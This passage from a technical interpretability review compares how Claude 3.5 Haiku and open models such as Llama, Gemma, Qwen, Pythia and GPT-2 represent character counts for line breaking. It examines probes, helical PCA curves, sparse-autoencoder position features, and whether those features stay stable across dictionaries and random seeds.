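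Their R² was higher, at 0.86. They used only counts from 20 to 150, which have a standard deviation of about 38 characters, so the typical error was about 14 characters instead of 20. Leaving out the first part of each line may have removed difficult tokens. The two teams may also have fitted their probes differently, but T-Tech's write-up doesn't describe the regularization or how the data was split between training and testing.

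### Whether the count appears later than in Haiku

T-Tech reports that the best layer in its models was never one of the first two, and contrasts this with Haiku, where it says the signal peaked in very early layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the signal peaked there. They report a linear-probe score after layer 1 but do not compare scores across all of Haiku's layers, and the sharpening of their count probes suggests that the estimate is still improving after layer 1.

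The comparison is therefore between the best of many layers in the open models and a single early layer in Haiku. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that Haiku's count is already very accurate after layer 1, whereas the open models reach only moderate accuracy even at their best layer. Comparing all the models after layer 1 would show how much of the difference comes from how early they compute the count.

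Layer numbers also exaggerate the differences among the open models. Pythia-160m peaks at layer 3 and Pythia-410m at layer 6, but both peaks are a quarter of the way through the network. Llama and Qwen peak at around 15% of their depth. If T-Tech numbers layers from zero, each peak comes one layer later than the table's fractions imply, which adds between 2 and 8 percentage points. Outsiders can't place Haiku on this scale because Anthropic hasn't published how many layers it has.

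Probe scores for Gemma-3-4B and GPT-2 peak about halfway through the layers. These two models also have the lowest scores, and even a probe that works poorly at every layer will do slightly better at some than at others, so the location of their peaks may not mean much.

### Three components instead of six

The average activations in most of the open models follow a smooth, ordered curve, as Haiku's do, but the curve is simpler. Three components capture at least 93.9% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, while it takes six to capture 95% in Haiku. Adding three more components in Llama-3.1-8B raises the total only from 97.1% to 98.0%. Gemma-2-9B is a partial exception, since a fourth component raises its total from 93.9% to 97.6%.

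A less precise count could explain the difference, since the capacity argument predicts fewer bends when a model distinguishes fewer values. The datasets could also explain it, because Haiku's averages combine text of 28 widths and the mix of widths changes with the count, which could add variation that single-width text lacks. Rewrapping T-Tech's documents to Haiku's widths and repeating the PCA would show which explanation is better.

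Sinii and Balagansky also measured how the curve turns in four of the seven models. They plotted the averages in the first two components, calculated the angle of each point around the center, and fitted a straight line to the angles. They used the line's slope to estimate how many characters a full turn would take.

| Model | Average turn per character | Steps in the main direction | Characters per full turn | R² of the fit |
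|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° counterclockwise | 99.2% | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° counterclockwise | 97.7% | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° clockwise | 80.0% | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° clockwise | 57.7% | 177.1 | 0.894 |

T-Tech concludes from this that the direction of rotation depends on the model, but the direction has no meaning because PCA determines each axis only up to its sign. Reversing one axis turns a clockwise curve into a counterclockwise one without changing the model. The consistency of the steps is more informative. GPT-2's steps go in the main direction only 57.7% of the time, barely more than chance.

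The fitted period is close to 155 characters in all three of the stronger models, and Todd and colleagues obtained 154.77 for Llama. However, T-Tech itself notes that the period matches the length of the wrapped lines. A curve that made roughly one turn per line would have a period near 150 in this dataset, whatever the model was tracking.

Even a sequence with no counting mechanism can produce a similar period. For a long random walk divided into 150 points, the wave formula of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein implies a fitted period of about 184 characters, close to GPT-2's 177, and a straight line would fit the angles with an R² of about 0.98. The random walk also turns faster in the middle than at the ends, as the open models seem to. Llama would complete a circle in 186 characters at its average turn of 1.94° per character, but the fitted line, which gives less weight to the slow ends, implies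 155.

Llama's curve differs from a random walk in one respect, the order of its components. Todd and colleagues report that the first two components rotate while the third rises almost steadily with the count. In a random walk, the steady component comes first. A pure random walk therefore describes Llama's curve poorly, but a smooth signal for the fraction of the line used could still produce it.

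Researchers could test whether the curve follows the number of characters or the fraction of the line used by wrapping the same documents to 75 characters and projecting the new averages onto the directions found at 150. If it follows the number of characters, it should cover about half a turn and overlap with the first half of the original curve. If it follows the fraction of the line used, it should still make nearly a full turn.

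### Whether the helix itself matters

PCA of averages does not show how closely individual tokens follow the curve. Todd and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B by projecting tokens into a three-dimensional space defined by probes, where an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance. This is a good fit for single tokens, though well below the 96.8% of variance that three principal components capture among the averages.

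They also tested whether pushing the activations toward a helix would improve line breaking. They trained a small set of additional weights in layers 0 to 5, using only a target for the layer 5 activations. The training didn't reward correct newline predictions. The table gives the average error over all widths up to 300 characters.

| Training target at layer 5 | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 characters |
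| Ideal helix | 7.3 characters |
| Character count along one direction | 7.9 characters |
| Circle without the rising axis | 8.2 characters |
| Evenly spaced averages along a line | 8.4 characters |
| The model's own average curve, enlarged | 9.0 characters |
| Ideal helix in random directions | 10.6 characters |
| Correct next tokens (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 characters |

The helix gives the best result of any target for the activations, but training the model to represent the count along one direction is only 0.6 characters worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a more accurate count rather than from the helical shape. Even a helix in random directions helps, presumably because the model has to estimate the count to produce it.

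This experiment is the best available evidence that a clearer count leads to better line breaking in an open model. It is much weaker evidence that the count has to lie on a helix. The original model could still use the curve in its attention heads, as Haiku seems to, because training with a straight target doesn't prevent other parts of the activations from bending.

### Good counts with bad line breaks

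Probe scores only roughly predict how accurately a model breaks lines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m (0.744 compared with 0.724) but a much lower line-breaking accuracy (36.1% compared with 63.8%). The larger model must be better at something other than keeping an accurate count. It might estimate the line width more accurately, compare the width with the count more effectively, predict the next word better or simply be more likely to produce newlines.

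Gemma-3-4B shows the reverse pattern, with a probe score of only 0.491 but an accuracy of at least 63.9%, the minimum in the Gemma 3 family. The linear probe may be missing a count that the model represents accurately. If 150 counts were evenly spaced around a full circle, even the best linear probe would have an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61, because the highest and lowest counts would be neighbors. Logistic probes like those that Gurnee and colleagues used on Haiku could test this. Alternatively, Gemma-3-4B might rely more on the number of tokens, or on a count of remaining characters that the probe decodes poorly.

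Three components capture 98.2% of the variance among Gemma-3-4B's averages, the highest figure in the survey. The curve can be very compact even though the probe score is poor, because averaging removes the scatter among tokens with the same count.

Explaining the difference between the two Pythia models would require testing the later steps, including the comparison of count and width. The heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are a possible lead, but it is not known whether they break lines. The researchers searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output indicated that an end was near. The examples they selected include tweets in news articles and the cells of text tables, but not hard-wrapped prose. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so their findings are not fully independent support.

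Gurnee and colleagues have shared attribution graphs for a line-breaking prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Other teams can use these to start looking for the heads involved, but the Haiku paper doesn't analyze the graphs.

### Letter counting as a comparison

Some of the same models fail at another task that involves counting characters. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) gave Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The 10,000 examples were balanced so that the answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

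Linear probes could nevertheless read the correct count from the models' activations. At the last token of the word, they were more than 80% accurate at most layers, on words left out of their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% by the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues found no attention heads that specialized in carrying the count to that point, and found that the last layers favored the model's usual wrong answer over the correct one. They call this suppression, although it could also be described as a strong default that the count is too weak to override.

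Gemma-2-9B, which appears in both studies, predicts a newline at 77.9% of line ends but does little better than chance when asked how many times a letter appears in a word. Unlike letter counting, line breaking depends on the total length of the text and not on which letters it contains. Fixed-width text is also probably much more common in training data than questions about spelling, which would give models more training in using a line's character count than in using a letter count.

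The letter-counting result makes it less surprising that Pythia-160m breaks lines poorly despite having a fairly readable count, but the two failures may have different causes. To find where Pythia-160m fails, researchers could check whether its newline probability rises near the end of the line at any layer, and whether later layers then reduce it.

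## Finding position features in open models with sparse autoencoders

Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's ten counting features in a private dictionary, but other groups have published dictionaries for open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B versions. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS group, has 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Anyone can run wrapped text through these dictionaries and look for features whose activations vary with the character count.

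An SAE learns its features without using the character count, but the researcher uses the count to choose which of 100,000 or more features to examine, and that choice can introduce errors.

### Ranking features by variance

T-Tech searched for position features in three models, in five steps:

1. Choose a layer. T-Tech used the one with the best linear-probe score in each model.
2. Run the wrapped text through the model and the SAE, and record every feature's activation on every token.
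3. For each feature, average the activations of all tokens with the same character count c. These averages, m(c), form the feature's tuning curve.
4. Calculate how much the tuning curve varies: V = (1/N) Σ (m(c) − m̄)², where N is the number of different counts and m̄ is the average of m(c) over all of them.
5. Rank the features by V and plot the tuning curves of those at the top.

Gurnee and colleagues had used much the same method for Haiku, but they also required the curves to be smooth.

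Ranking features by their correlation with the character count would miss many of the features that matter. The table shows three invented features at seven character counts.

| Character count | Rising feature | Hill-shaped feature | Nearly flat feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
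| 130 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Correlation with count** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Variance** | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.002 |

We can learn a lot about the count from the hill-shaped feature, since a value of 2 means that the count is close to 70. It ranks first by variance, but its correlation with the count is zero, the same as for the nearly flat feature, because the rise on one side of the peak cancels the fall on the other.

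If the same hill peaked at 110 instead of 70, its variance would stay at 0.53 but its correlation would be 0.78. A search by correlation would therefore find features for the two ends of the line and miss those for the middle.

In an earlier search for features that follow token position, Chughtai and Lau (*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, 2024) used a third score. They averaged each feature's activation at every position and used the highest average as its score. This also finds hills, but a feature with a constant activation of 2 would score as high as the hill in the table.

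Variance, however, depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling a feature's activations quadruples its variance, so a strong feature whose activation changes only slightly along the line can outrank a weak one with a sharp peak. Dividing V by the feature's total variance over individual tokens would correct for this and give roughly the share of the feature's variance that the character count explains.

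A feature's activation can also vary along the line even if the model doesn't use that feature to count. A feature that responds to the first word after a newline would peak sharply at the start of the line. Because the wrapping never splits words, a token that fills the last space on a full line must complete a word, so a feature for word endings would be more active there. Peaks in the middle of the line are harder to explain this way.

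### Position features in Llama, Gemma and GPT-2

T-Tech used Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-9B and a dictionary from OpenAI researchers for GPT-2. The table lists the five highest-ranked features for each model so that readers can look them up.

| Model | Layer | Highest-ranked features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 2424, 72720, 73327, 126269, 4041 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 124789, 114007, 862, 41464, 44341 |
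| GPT-2 | 6 | 104860, 72264, 6666, 117724, 22611 |

Feature 126269 in Llama peaks near a count of 62, and feature 44341 in Gemma peaks near 69. Both peaks are close to the middle of a 150-character line, where a search by correlation works worst. GPT-2's features have less regular tuning curves and respond mostly near the ends of the line. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line. T-Tech concludes that the models use a set of features tuned to different positions rather than a single counter.

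T-Tech inserted every newline based on length alone, so where a line begins has almost nothing to do with the content. A feature that ignored the inserted newlines would have a nearly flat tuning curve. The Llama and Gemma features do not, so they must respond to the line breaks in some way.

The first line of each document starts where the document starts, so a feature that responds only to a document's first few tokens would appear to favor the start of the line. GPT-2 receives absolute token position directly, so such features might explain some of its preference for the ends of the line. Repeating the analysis without the first line of each document would show whether they do.

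T-Tech used only one line width, so it is unclear what the features measure, as with the probes. Feature 126269 peaks near character 62, with 88 characters remaining in the line. Rewrapping the documents to 100 characters should leave the peak near 62 if the feature follows the character count, move it to about 12 if it follows the characters remaining, and move it to about 41 if it follows the fraction of the line used.

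T-Tech also tested whether the selected features account for the curve that the average activations form. If the columns of a matrix D are the features' decoder directions, the part of an average vector μ_c that lies in their span is

D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀμ_c

T-Tech plotted these projections in the same principal components as the original averages. In Llama and Gemma, the two curves nearly overlap in the first five components, but they match less closely in Llama's sixth. The gaps are larger in GPT-2, mainly in the middle components.

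### What random features would show

T-Tech reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, but we can work out roughly what one would show.

The coverage of the line is weak evidence, because 20 features unrelated to position would also appear to cover almost all of it. Each feature's average would still peak somewhere, and with random noise the peak is equally likely to be at any count. The lowest and highest of 20 such peaks would be about 136 characters apart on average (150 × 19/21).

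The heights and shapes of the peaks are more informative. T-Tech's sample has at least 10,000 lines of about 30 tokens, which gives around 2,000 tokens for each count. If a feature is active on 10% of tokens with a strength of 1, its average is 0.1, and chance would typically move the average at any one count by about 0.007. A tall, smooth peak in such a feature's tuning curve is very unlikely to be noise. But a feature that is active on one token in a thousand would have only about two active tokens at each count, and its averages would fluctuate by about 70%. Recomputing the tuning curves on a second set of documents would help identify accidental peaks.

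The right baseline for the projection test is harder to choose. Twenty random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would capture about 20/4,096, or 0.5%, of a vector's squared length on average. The overlap in Llama is much larger, but SAE features are far from random directions, since training places them where activations vary. A fairer comparison would use many sets of features from the same dictionary, matched to the selected ones for how often and how strongly they are active. T-Tech also doesn't state how many features it used for the projection, and adding features can only improve the fit.

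Some of the overlap follows from how T-Tech chose the features. A feature's average activation can change along the line only if its encoder direction overlaps with the directions in which the model's activations change. An SAE's encoder and decoder directions usually resemble each other, so features with high variance tend to span part of the curve. But GPT-2's poorer result shows that a close match isn't guaranteed.

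Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter test for Haiku. They rebuilt the activations from the ten features' actual strengths, whereas a projection can combine the decoder directions in whatever proportions fit best, including negative ones. T-Tech's features could therefore span the right subspace and still give a poor estimate of the count. Rebuilding the curve from the features' recorded activations would require only a small addition to T-Tech's published code.

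### Why automatic labels miss counting features

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring feature dictionaries, shows short descriptions of many features, written by a language model that reads example texts with each feature's activations. T-Tech found that these descriptions often sounded plausible but only partly matched how the features track position. T-Tech didn't score the descriptions or report how often this mismatch occurred.

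Neuronpedia's pages for other features show how such labels are made. The dashboard for one Gemma 2 2B feature draws on 24,576 passages from the Pile, each 128 tokens long. GPT-4o mini wrote the label for a Llama Scope feature from pairs of tokens and activations. Another Gemma 2 2B feature has two unrelated, unscored labels. One describes line breaks at the start of a paragraph or section, and the other describes technical and legal documents.

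This method is badly suited to a counting feature. Tokens that fall about 62 characters into a line have no topic or grammatical role in common. To find what they share, the labeling model would have to locate the previous newline and add up the lengths of the tokens since then. Nothing in a list of tokens and activations suggests doing this, so the model is more likely to describe the subject of the passages or mention newlines in general.

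The examples are also a poor test because most text in a general collection isn't wrapped to a fixed width, and a passage of 128 tokens holds only about four lines of 150 characters. Even a wrapped passage has a single width, so the labeling model can't distinguish a feature that tracks characters so far in the line from one that tracks characters remaining.

Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble when they read examples of Haiku's features themselves. They suspect that better automatic labels, written by AI agents that can do more than read examples, would speed up this kind of work. Such an agent could wrap the same passage at several widths and check whether the feature's activations change. If the feature really represented legal documents, they should change little.

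A label about content may still be correct. A feature might respond to dates and also be stronger in the middle of a line, but its tuning curve would show only the effect of position because averaging removes the response to dates. How much of the feature's variance the count explains would indicate which description is more useful.

A label for one feature may also leave out larger structure. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that individual SAE features often capture only local pieces of a larger curve or surface. Goodfire, an interpretability company, therefore groups features by statistical dependencies between when they activate and examines the space each group spans. It found several such structures in Llama-3.1-8B. Running this method on wrapped text would be a good test of the counting curve, because researchers would not need to supply the character count. If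 T-Tech's selected features fell into one group, the selection would look much less arbitrary.

### Latents that follow sentences and paragraphs

Sun and colleagues found a different kind of position feature in Gemma 2 2B while studying dense latents, which are SAE features active on more than 10% of tokens. SAE training is supposed to produce features that are rarely active, so researchers had disagreed about whether dense latents reflect something in the model or result from a flaw in the training.

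Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the decoder direction of each dense latent in Gemma Scope's dictionaries of about 16,000 features, using 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. They calculated the rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the last period, from the last newline and from the start of the context. They counted a latent as following the sentence, the paragraph or the context if the corresponding correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

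| Type | Example in layer 5 | Where the type is common |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4341 | Before layer 10 |
| Paragraph | 8680 | Before layer 10 |
| Context | 697 | Throughout the model |

The cutoff is loose, since a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks. The sentence and paragraph types are also hard to separate. A newline often follows a period, so latents that correlate with distance from one usually correlate with distance from the other.

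The evidence that paragraph latents ignore newlines added only for formatting comes from one published example, with one latent (8680) and one passage, so it doesn't show how general this behavior is. But it does show that a feature's correlation with distance from a newline isn't enough to establish that the feature measures line length.

This gives T-Tech's method an advantage because every newline in its documents was artificial. A latent that behaved like 8680 would have had a nearly flat tuning curve and a low rank.

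Sun and colleagues did not find character-count features, but their method would probably have missed them. Rank correlation, like ordinary correlation, misses features whose activation peaks in the middle of a line. The restriction to dense latents may also have excluded them. Usually two of Haiku's ten features are active at any given count, so in wrapped text each would be active on about a fifth of the tokens and would qualify as dense. But the same features might almost never be active in ordinary web text, where fixed-width lines are rare.

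Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training itself produces dense latents by training new SAEs on altered activations from layer 25, the model's last layer. They first removed the subspace spanned by an existing SAE's dense latents. The new SAE developed far fewer dense latents than before. It would probably have developed about as many if training created them regardless of the model's activations. When the researchers instead removed a subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, many dense latents appeared again. Both results held at two dictionary sizes. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

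This is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the model's activations. The evidence is less direct for the position latents, since the sentence and paragraph types occur mainly before layer 10. In the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and another 20% promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. Repeating the test at layer 5 would show whether the sentence and paragraph latents also come from something in the model's activations.

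Even then, an individual latent might not match a single quantity in the model. Sun and colleagues point out that dense latents are so often active together that an SAE could represent the right subspace with the wrong directions. A latent that follows both periods and newlines could mix two signals that the model represents separately.

### Counting features in Gemma 3

The original Gemma Scope covers only Gemma 2. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for counting features in Gemma 3 4B with a newer transcoder, presumably from Gemma Scope 2. Piotrowski works at Anthropic and Shabalin was in its fellows program, so their work is not a fully independent check on the Haiku study, but the model and the transcoder are both open.

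They wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at 11 line widths, from 30 to 80 characters, and calculated tuning curves for the transcoder's features and the model's own MLP neurons. They kept curves with a clear peak between 10 and 70 characters and a width at half height of 8 to 35 characters, rather than ranking the curves by variance. This filter kept 142 features across the model's 34 layers, but the researchers consider it too loose.

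Layer 20 has features that peak at different points along the line, as in Haiku. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the eight with the cleanest peaks and found that seven each track the tuning curve of a single neuron. For most of these, the feature's encoder and decoder weights also point in nearly the same directions as the neuron's. The eighth has a broad peak and no neuron with similar weights.

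The match with neurons matters because a peak that also appears in one of the model's own neurons can't be an artifact of the transcoder. But the rank correlations between the paired tuning curves range from 0.44 to 0.98, so some of the pairs match only loosely. The researchers also selected the eight features for their clean peaks, and only 27 of the 142 features that passed the filter closely match a neuron's weights.

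The 11 widths, like Haiku's 28, separate character count from characters remaining less well at high counts. Suppose a feature responds only when ten characters remain. At a count of 20, that happens at one of the 11 widths. At a count of 70, only the widths of 70, 75 and 80 are still possible, so it happens at one of three. The feature's tuning curve would rise to a peak near 70, and the feature could pass the filter without tracking character count at all, so a peak at a lower count is more convincing evidence that a feature tracks it.

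The counting curve also appears late in Gemma 3 4B. In the early layers, the averages for different counts lie roughly along a line, bunched together at one end. They form a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22, more than halfway through the model, whereas Haiku has a clear curve by layer 2. T-Tech's weak linear probe for Gemma-3-4B also scored highest at layer 18. The two teams used different texts and widths, so their agreement is less likely to be an accident.

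Peaked features that match neurons also begin to appear at layer 18, but this is weaker evidence that counting starts there, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features of all kinds rarely match neurons in the first half of the model.

The researchers mention that the count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, and that removing the peaked neurons in later layers reduces newline accuracy only slightly. Gemma 3 may therefore rely on an early estimate of the count that doesn't form a clear spiral. If so, the late curve, which most clearly resembles Haiku's geometry, would not be the representation that matters most for Gemma 3's predictions.

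### Attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B

Researchers could also look for counting features in the attribution graphs that Gurnee and colleagues shared for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Both models are reasonable choices because their families did fairly well in T-Tech's line-breaking test.

According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, such a graph includes the active features, the prompt's token embeddings and the dictionary's reconstruction errors. Their effects on one another add up because the method replaces each MLP with a transcoder and holds the attention patterns fixed.

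Neuronpedia builds its Gemma 2 2B graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders. According to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* (2025), Hanna and Piotrowski released transcoders for Qwen3-4B in August 2025, two months before the Haiku study appeared. Anyone can open the two graphs in a browser, but neither appears to have a published analysis.

An analysis would need more than the graphs. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that information moved from an earlier newline to the last token, but not why a head attended to that newline. That attention was the central step in Haiku, and Gurnee and colleagues analyzed it with a separate calculation that splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. The most important pair was a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters and a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60.

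Transcoders may also miss much of the counting, because they represent what MLPs compute, and attention heads do most of the counting in Haiku. The crosscoder that Gurnee and colleagues used for Haiku could pick up the heads' contributions from the residual stream. If the open models count the same way, much of the calculation will take place in the edges between transcoder features, and few features may represent the count itself. An SAE trained on the residual stream would complement the transcoders, and Gemma Scope already includes one for every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

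The automatic labels could also mislead readers, for the same reasons as in T-Tech's survey. A feature that measures the width of the previous line is active on newlines, so it is likely to be labeled a newline feature. Before interpreting either graph, researchers should compute tuning curves for that graph's most influential features on text with several line widths. They could then change the prompt so that a shorter word comes next, as in the aluminum and tin examples, and see which features change. Those for the count, the width and the remaining space should hardly change, while those that respond when the next word is too long should switch off.

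## Whether different feature dictionaries find the same position features

The searches for counting features used dictionaries of different kinds and sizes: a crosscoder for Haiku, SAEs in T-Tech's survey, and a transcoder in Shabalin and Piotrowski's work. If one model seems to have more counting features than another, or features with narrower peaks, the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

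### Covering one curve with ten features or fifty

Suppose a model arranges 150 character counts evenly around a circle, and a dictionary represents each count with the single feature whose direction is closest. In a dictionary with ten evenly spaced features, each covers 15 counts, and the dictionary misses about 3% of the squared length of the model's vectors. With fifty features, each covers three counts, and the dictionary misses about 0.1%. Both dictionaries describe the same circle well. The table compares them, assuming that the larger dictionary includes the smaller one's ten directions.

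| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 10 and 50 |
| Counts covered by each feature | 15 and 3 |
| Cosine similarity between each of the fifty and the closest of the ten | At least 0.97 |
| Features among the fifty that can have a partner of their own | 10 |
| Correlation between the on/off activity of a narrow feature and that of the broad feature covering it | 0.43 |
| Subspace that the features span | The same plane |

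Depending on the measure, the two dictionaries agree completely or hardly at all, although the model is the same.

Two dictionaries could find different position features even if each had ten features. If positions lay on a circle, a dictionary with all its peaks shifted by seven counts could work just as well as the original. A line of text differs from a circle because it has a beginning.

### Haiku's features in dictionaries of different sizes

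Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of different sizes trained on Haiku. The character-count features had very similar tuning curves, with the same gradual widening, and the geometry of their directions was fairly consistent. The researchers conclude that this division of the curve is "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. If the first feature always has to cover the lowest counts, the next has to begin where the first fades, and so on along the line.

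Anchoring could explain why the peaks fall in the same places, but not why a larger dictionary wouldn't use more and narrower features. The noise in Haiku's count may be part of the reason, since a feature covering only three counts would often be active at the wrong ones. Gurnee and colleagues offer anchoring only as a hypothesis. One test would be whether dictionaries agree more closely on the first few peaks than on later ones.

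The same appendix contains some evidence against a single canonical set of features. In one dictionary, three features are active at positions from roughly 20 to 45 characters. The first is active at every line width, the second is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active close to the end of the line. These features therefore divide the range by line width rather than into shorter ranges of positions.

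This kind of splitting makes features hard to count. For example, 30 characters into a line, 25 of the 28 line widths in the Haiku dataset are still possible, but only three leave ten characters or fewer. If the third feature is active mainly in those cases, its average over all widths will have a low peak in the same place as the other two, and the tuning curve won't show how it differs from them. In text wrapped only at 150 characters, as in T-Tech's survey, the feature would hardly be active at that position. Two studies could therefore find different numbers of features for the same part of the line, even with the same model and dictionary.

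### Whether larger dictionaries keep dividing the curve

There is a theoretical reason to expect finer and finer division. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating a fixed number of latents among the properties that a model represents. The total loss is

Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

Here p_i is how often property i occurs, n_i is the number of latents assigned to it, and L_i is the loss that remains with that many latents. A property that is either present or absent needs only one latent. If a property lies along a curve, each additional latent can reduce the loss a little more, as in the step from ten features to fifty. If that property is common enough, another latent for it may reduce the total loss more than a first latent for a rare property.

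The paper assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common property falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a property falls as n^−β when n latents are assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of properties with at least one latent grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as the size to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about five times as many properties. In one simulation with a single loss curve of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million properties.

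Michaud and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data. On a circle, the SAEs gained slightly from dividing it among dozens of latents. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. That version is probably more realistic, since features in real models vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider it the best argument against the worry. They leave the question open for real models because they know neither α nor β. (They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents in Gemma Scope are active, but the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their own formula.)

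Two latents per dimension would give twelve for Haiku's six-dimensional count subspace, which is close to the ten that Gurnee and colleagues found, though probably by coincidence. In the artificial data, the latents seem to form opposite pairs, one per dimension, whereas Haiku's features peak one after another along the line. Michaud and colleagues also don't know how ripples in a curve would affect the result.

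Gurnee and colleagues cite the agreement between their crosscoders as evidence that runaway division doesn't happen in Haiku's counting features. That seems right for the sizes they compared. Some similar evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B. In the fifty-feature example, neighboring features have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so fine division should leave many latents with near-duplicates. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12. They examined the pairs in one SAE and found that one member of each was never active.

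SAEs seem to use more latents than they need to represent other curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week. For each quantity, they added latents one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Among the latents for years, some tracked the final digit, so their tuning curves peaked every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A dictionary for character count could conceivably contain similar repeating features, and a search for features with a single peak, like the search in Gemma 3, would discard them.

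### Retraining a dictionary with another random seed

Changing the random seed, unlike changing the size, tests whether a second training run of the same kind finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160m. Both trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

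The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a unique latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and only 30% did for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160m with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

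If character-count features were typical, retraining the dictionary with a new seed would recover only three or four out of ten. The true share may be higher, because seed dependence varies widely with the training method. The low figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with an older type of SAE that uses a sparsity penalty instead. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew.

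According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so if a counting feature appears in several Gemma Scope dictionaries, they are not fully independent confirmations.

The best clue about position features comes from the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using two seeds at each of several sizes. In the smallest transcoders, with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features recurred in the other seed. In the largest, with a million, only about 22,000 did. But at both sizes, more than 90% of the features whose weights closely match one of the model's own neurons recurred.

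Most of the clean line-position features in layer 20 match a neuron in this way, so they would probably survive retraining too. This is an inference from one layer and transcoder to another, and it wouldn't apply to Haiku's early-layer features unless they also match neurons. A direct test would retrain a dictionary with several random seeds and compare the features' tuning curves on wrapped text. In their appendix, Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes but did not compare seeds.

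### The days of the week in Gemma 2 2B

Language models are known to arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the days are a useful test of whether a dictionary recovers a curve. In 2026 a researcher reproduced this result in Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder, using questions about which day comes a given number of days after another. At layer 20, both the average transcoder values for the seven answers and the model's own activations formed a circle with the days in order.

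The transcoder's circle at first looked much cleaner than the raw activations, mostly because the raw activations for all seven days shared an average vector that made their cosine similarities close to 1. After the researcher subtracted this vector, neighboring days were more alike than distant ones in the raw activations too. The transcoder's circle was still modestly cleaner, with positive similarities between all neighboring days and negative similarities between all others.

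This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that dictionaries preserve curves. The published description of the calculation includes a matrix multiplication and a bias. That operation turns a circle into an ellipse, so almost any encoder would have kept the days in order unless a threshold then set the weaker features to zero. A random encoder of the same size would be a good control. The experiment also used only one dictionary, so it can't show whether another would divide the circle the same way.

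### Three ways to match features between models

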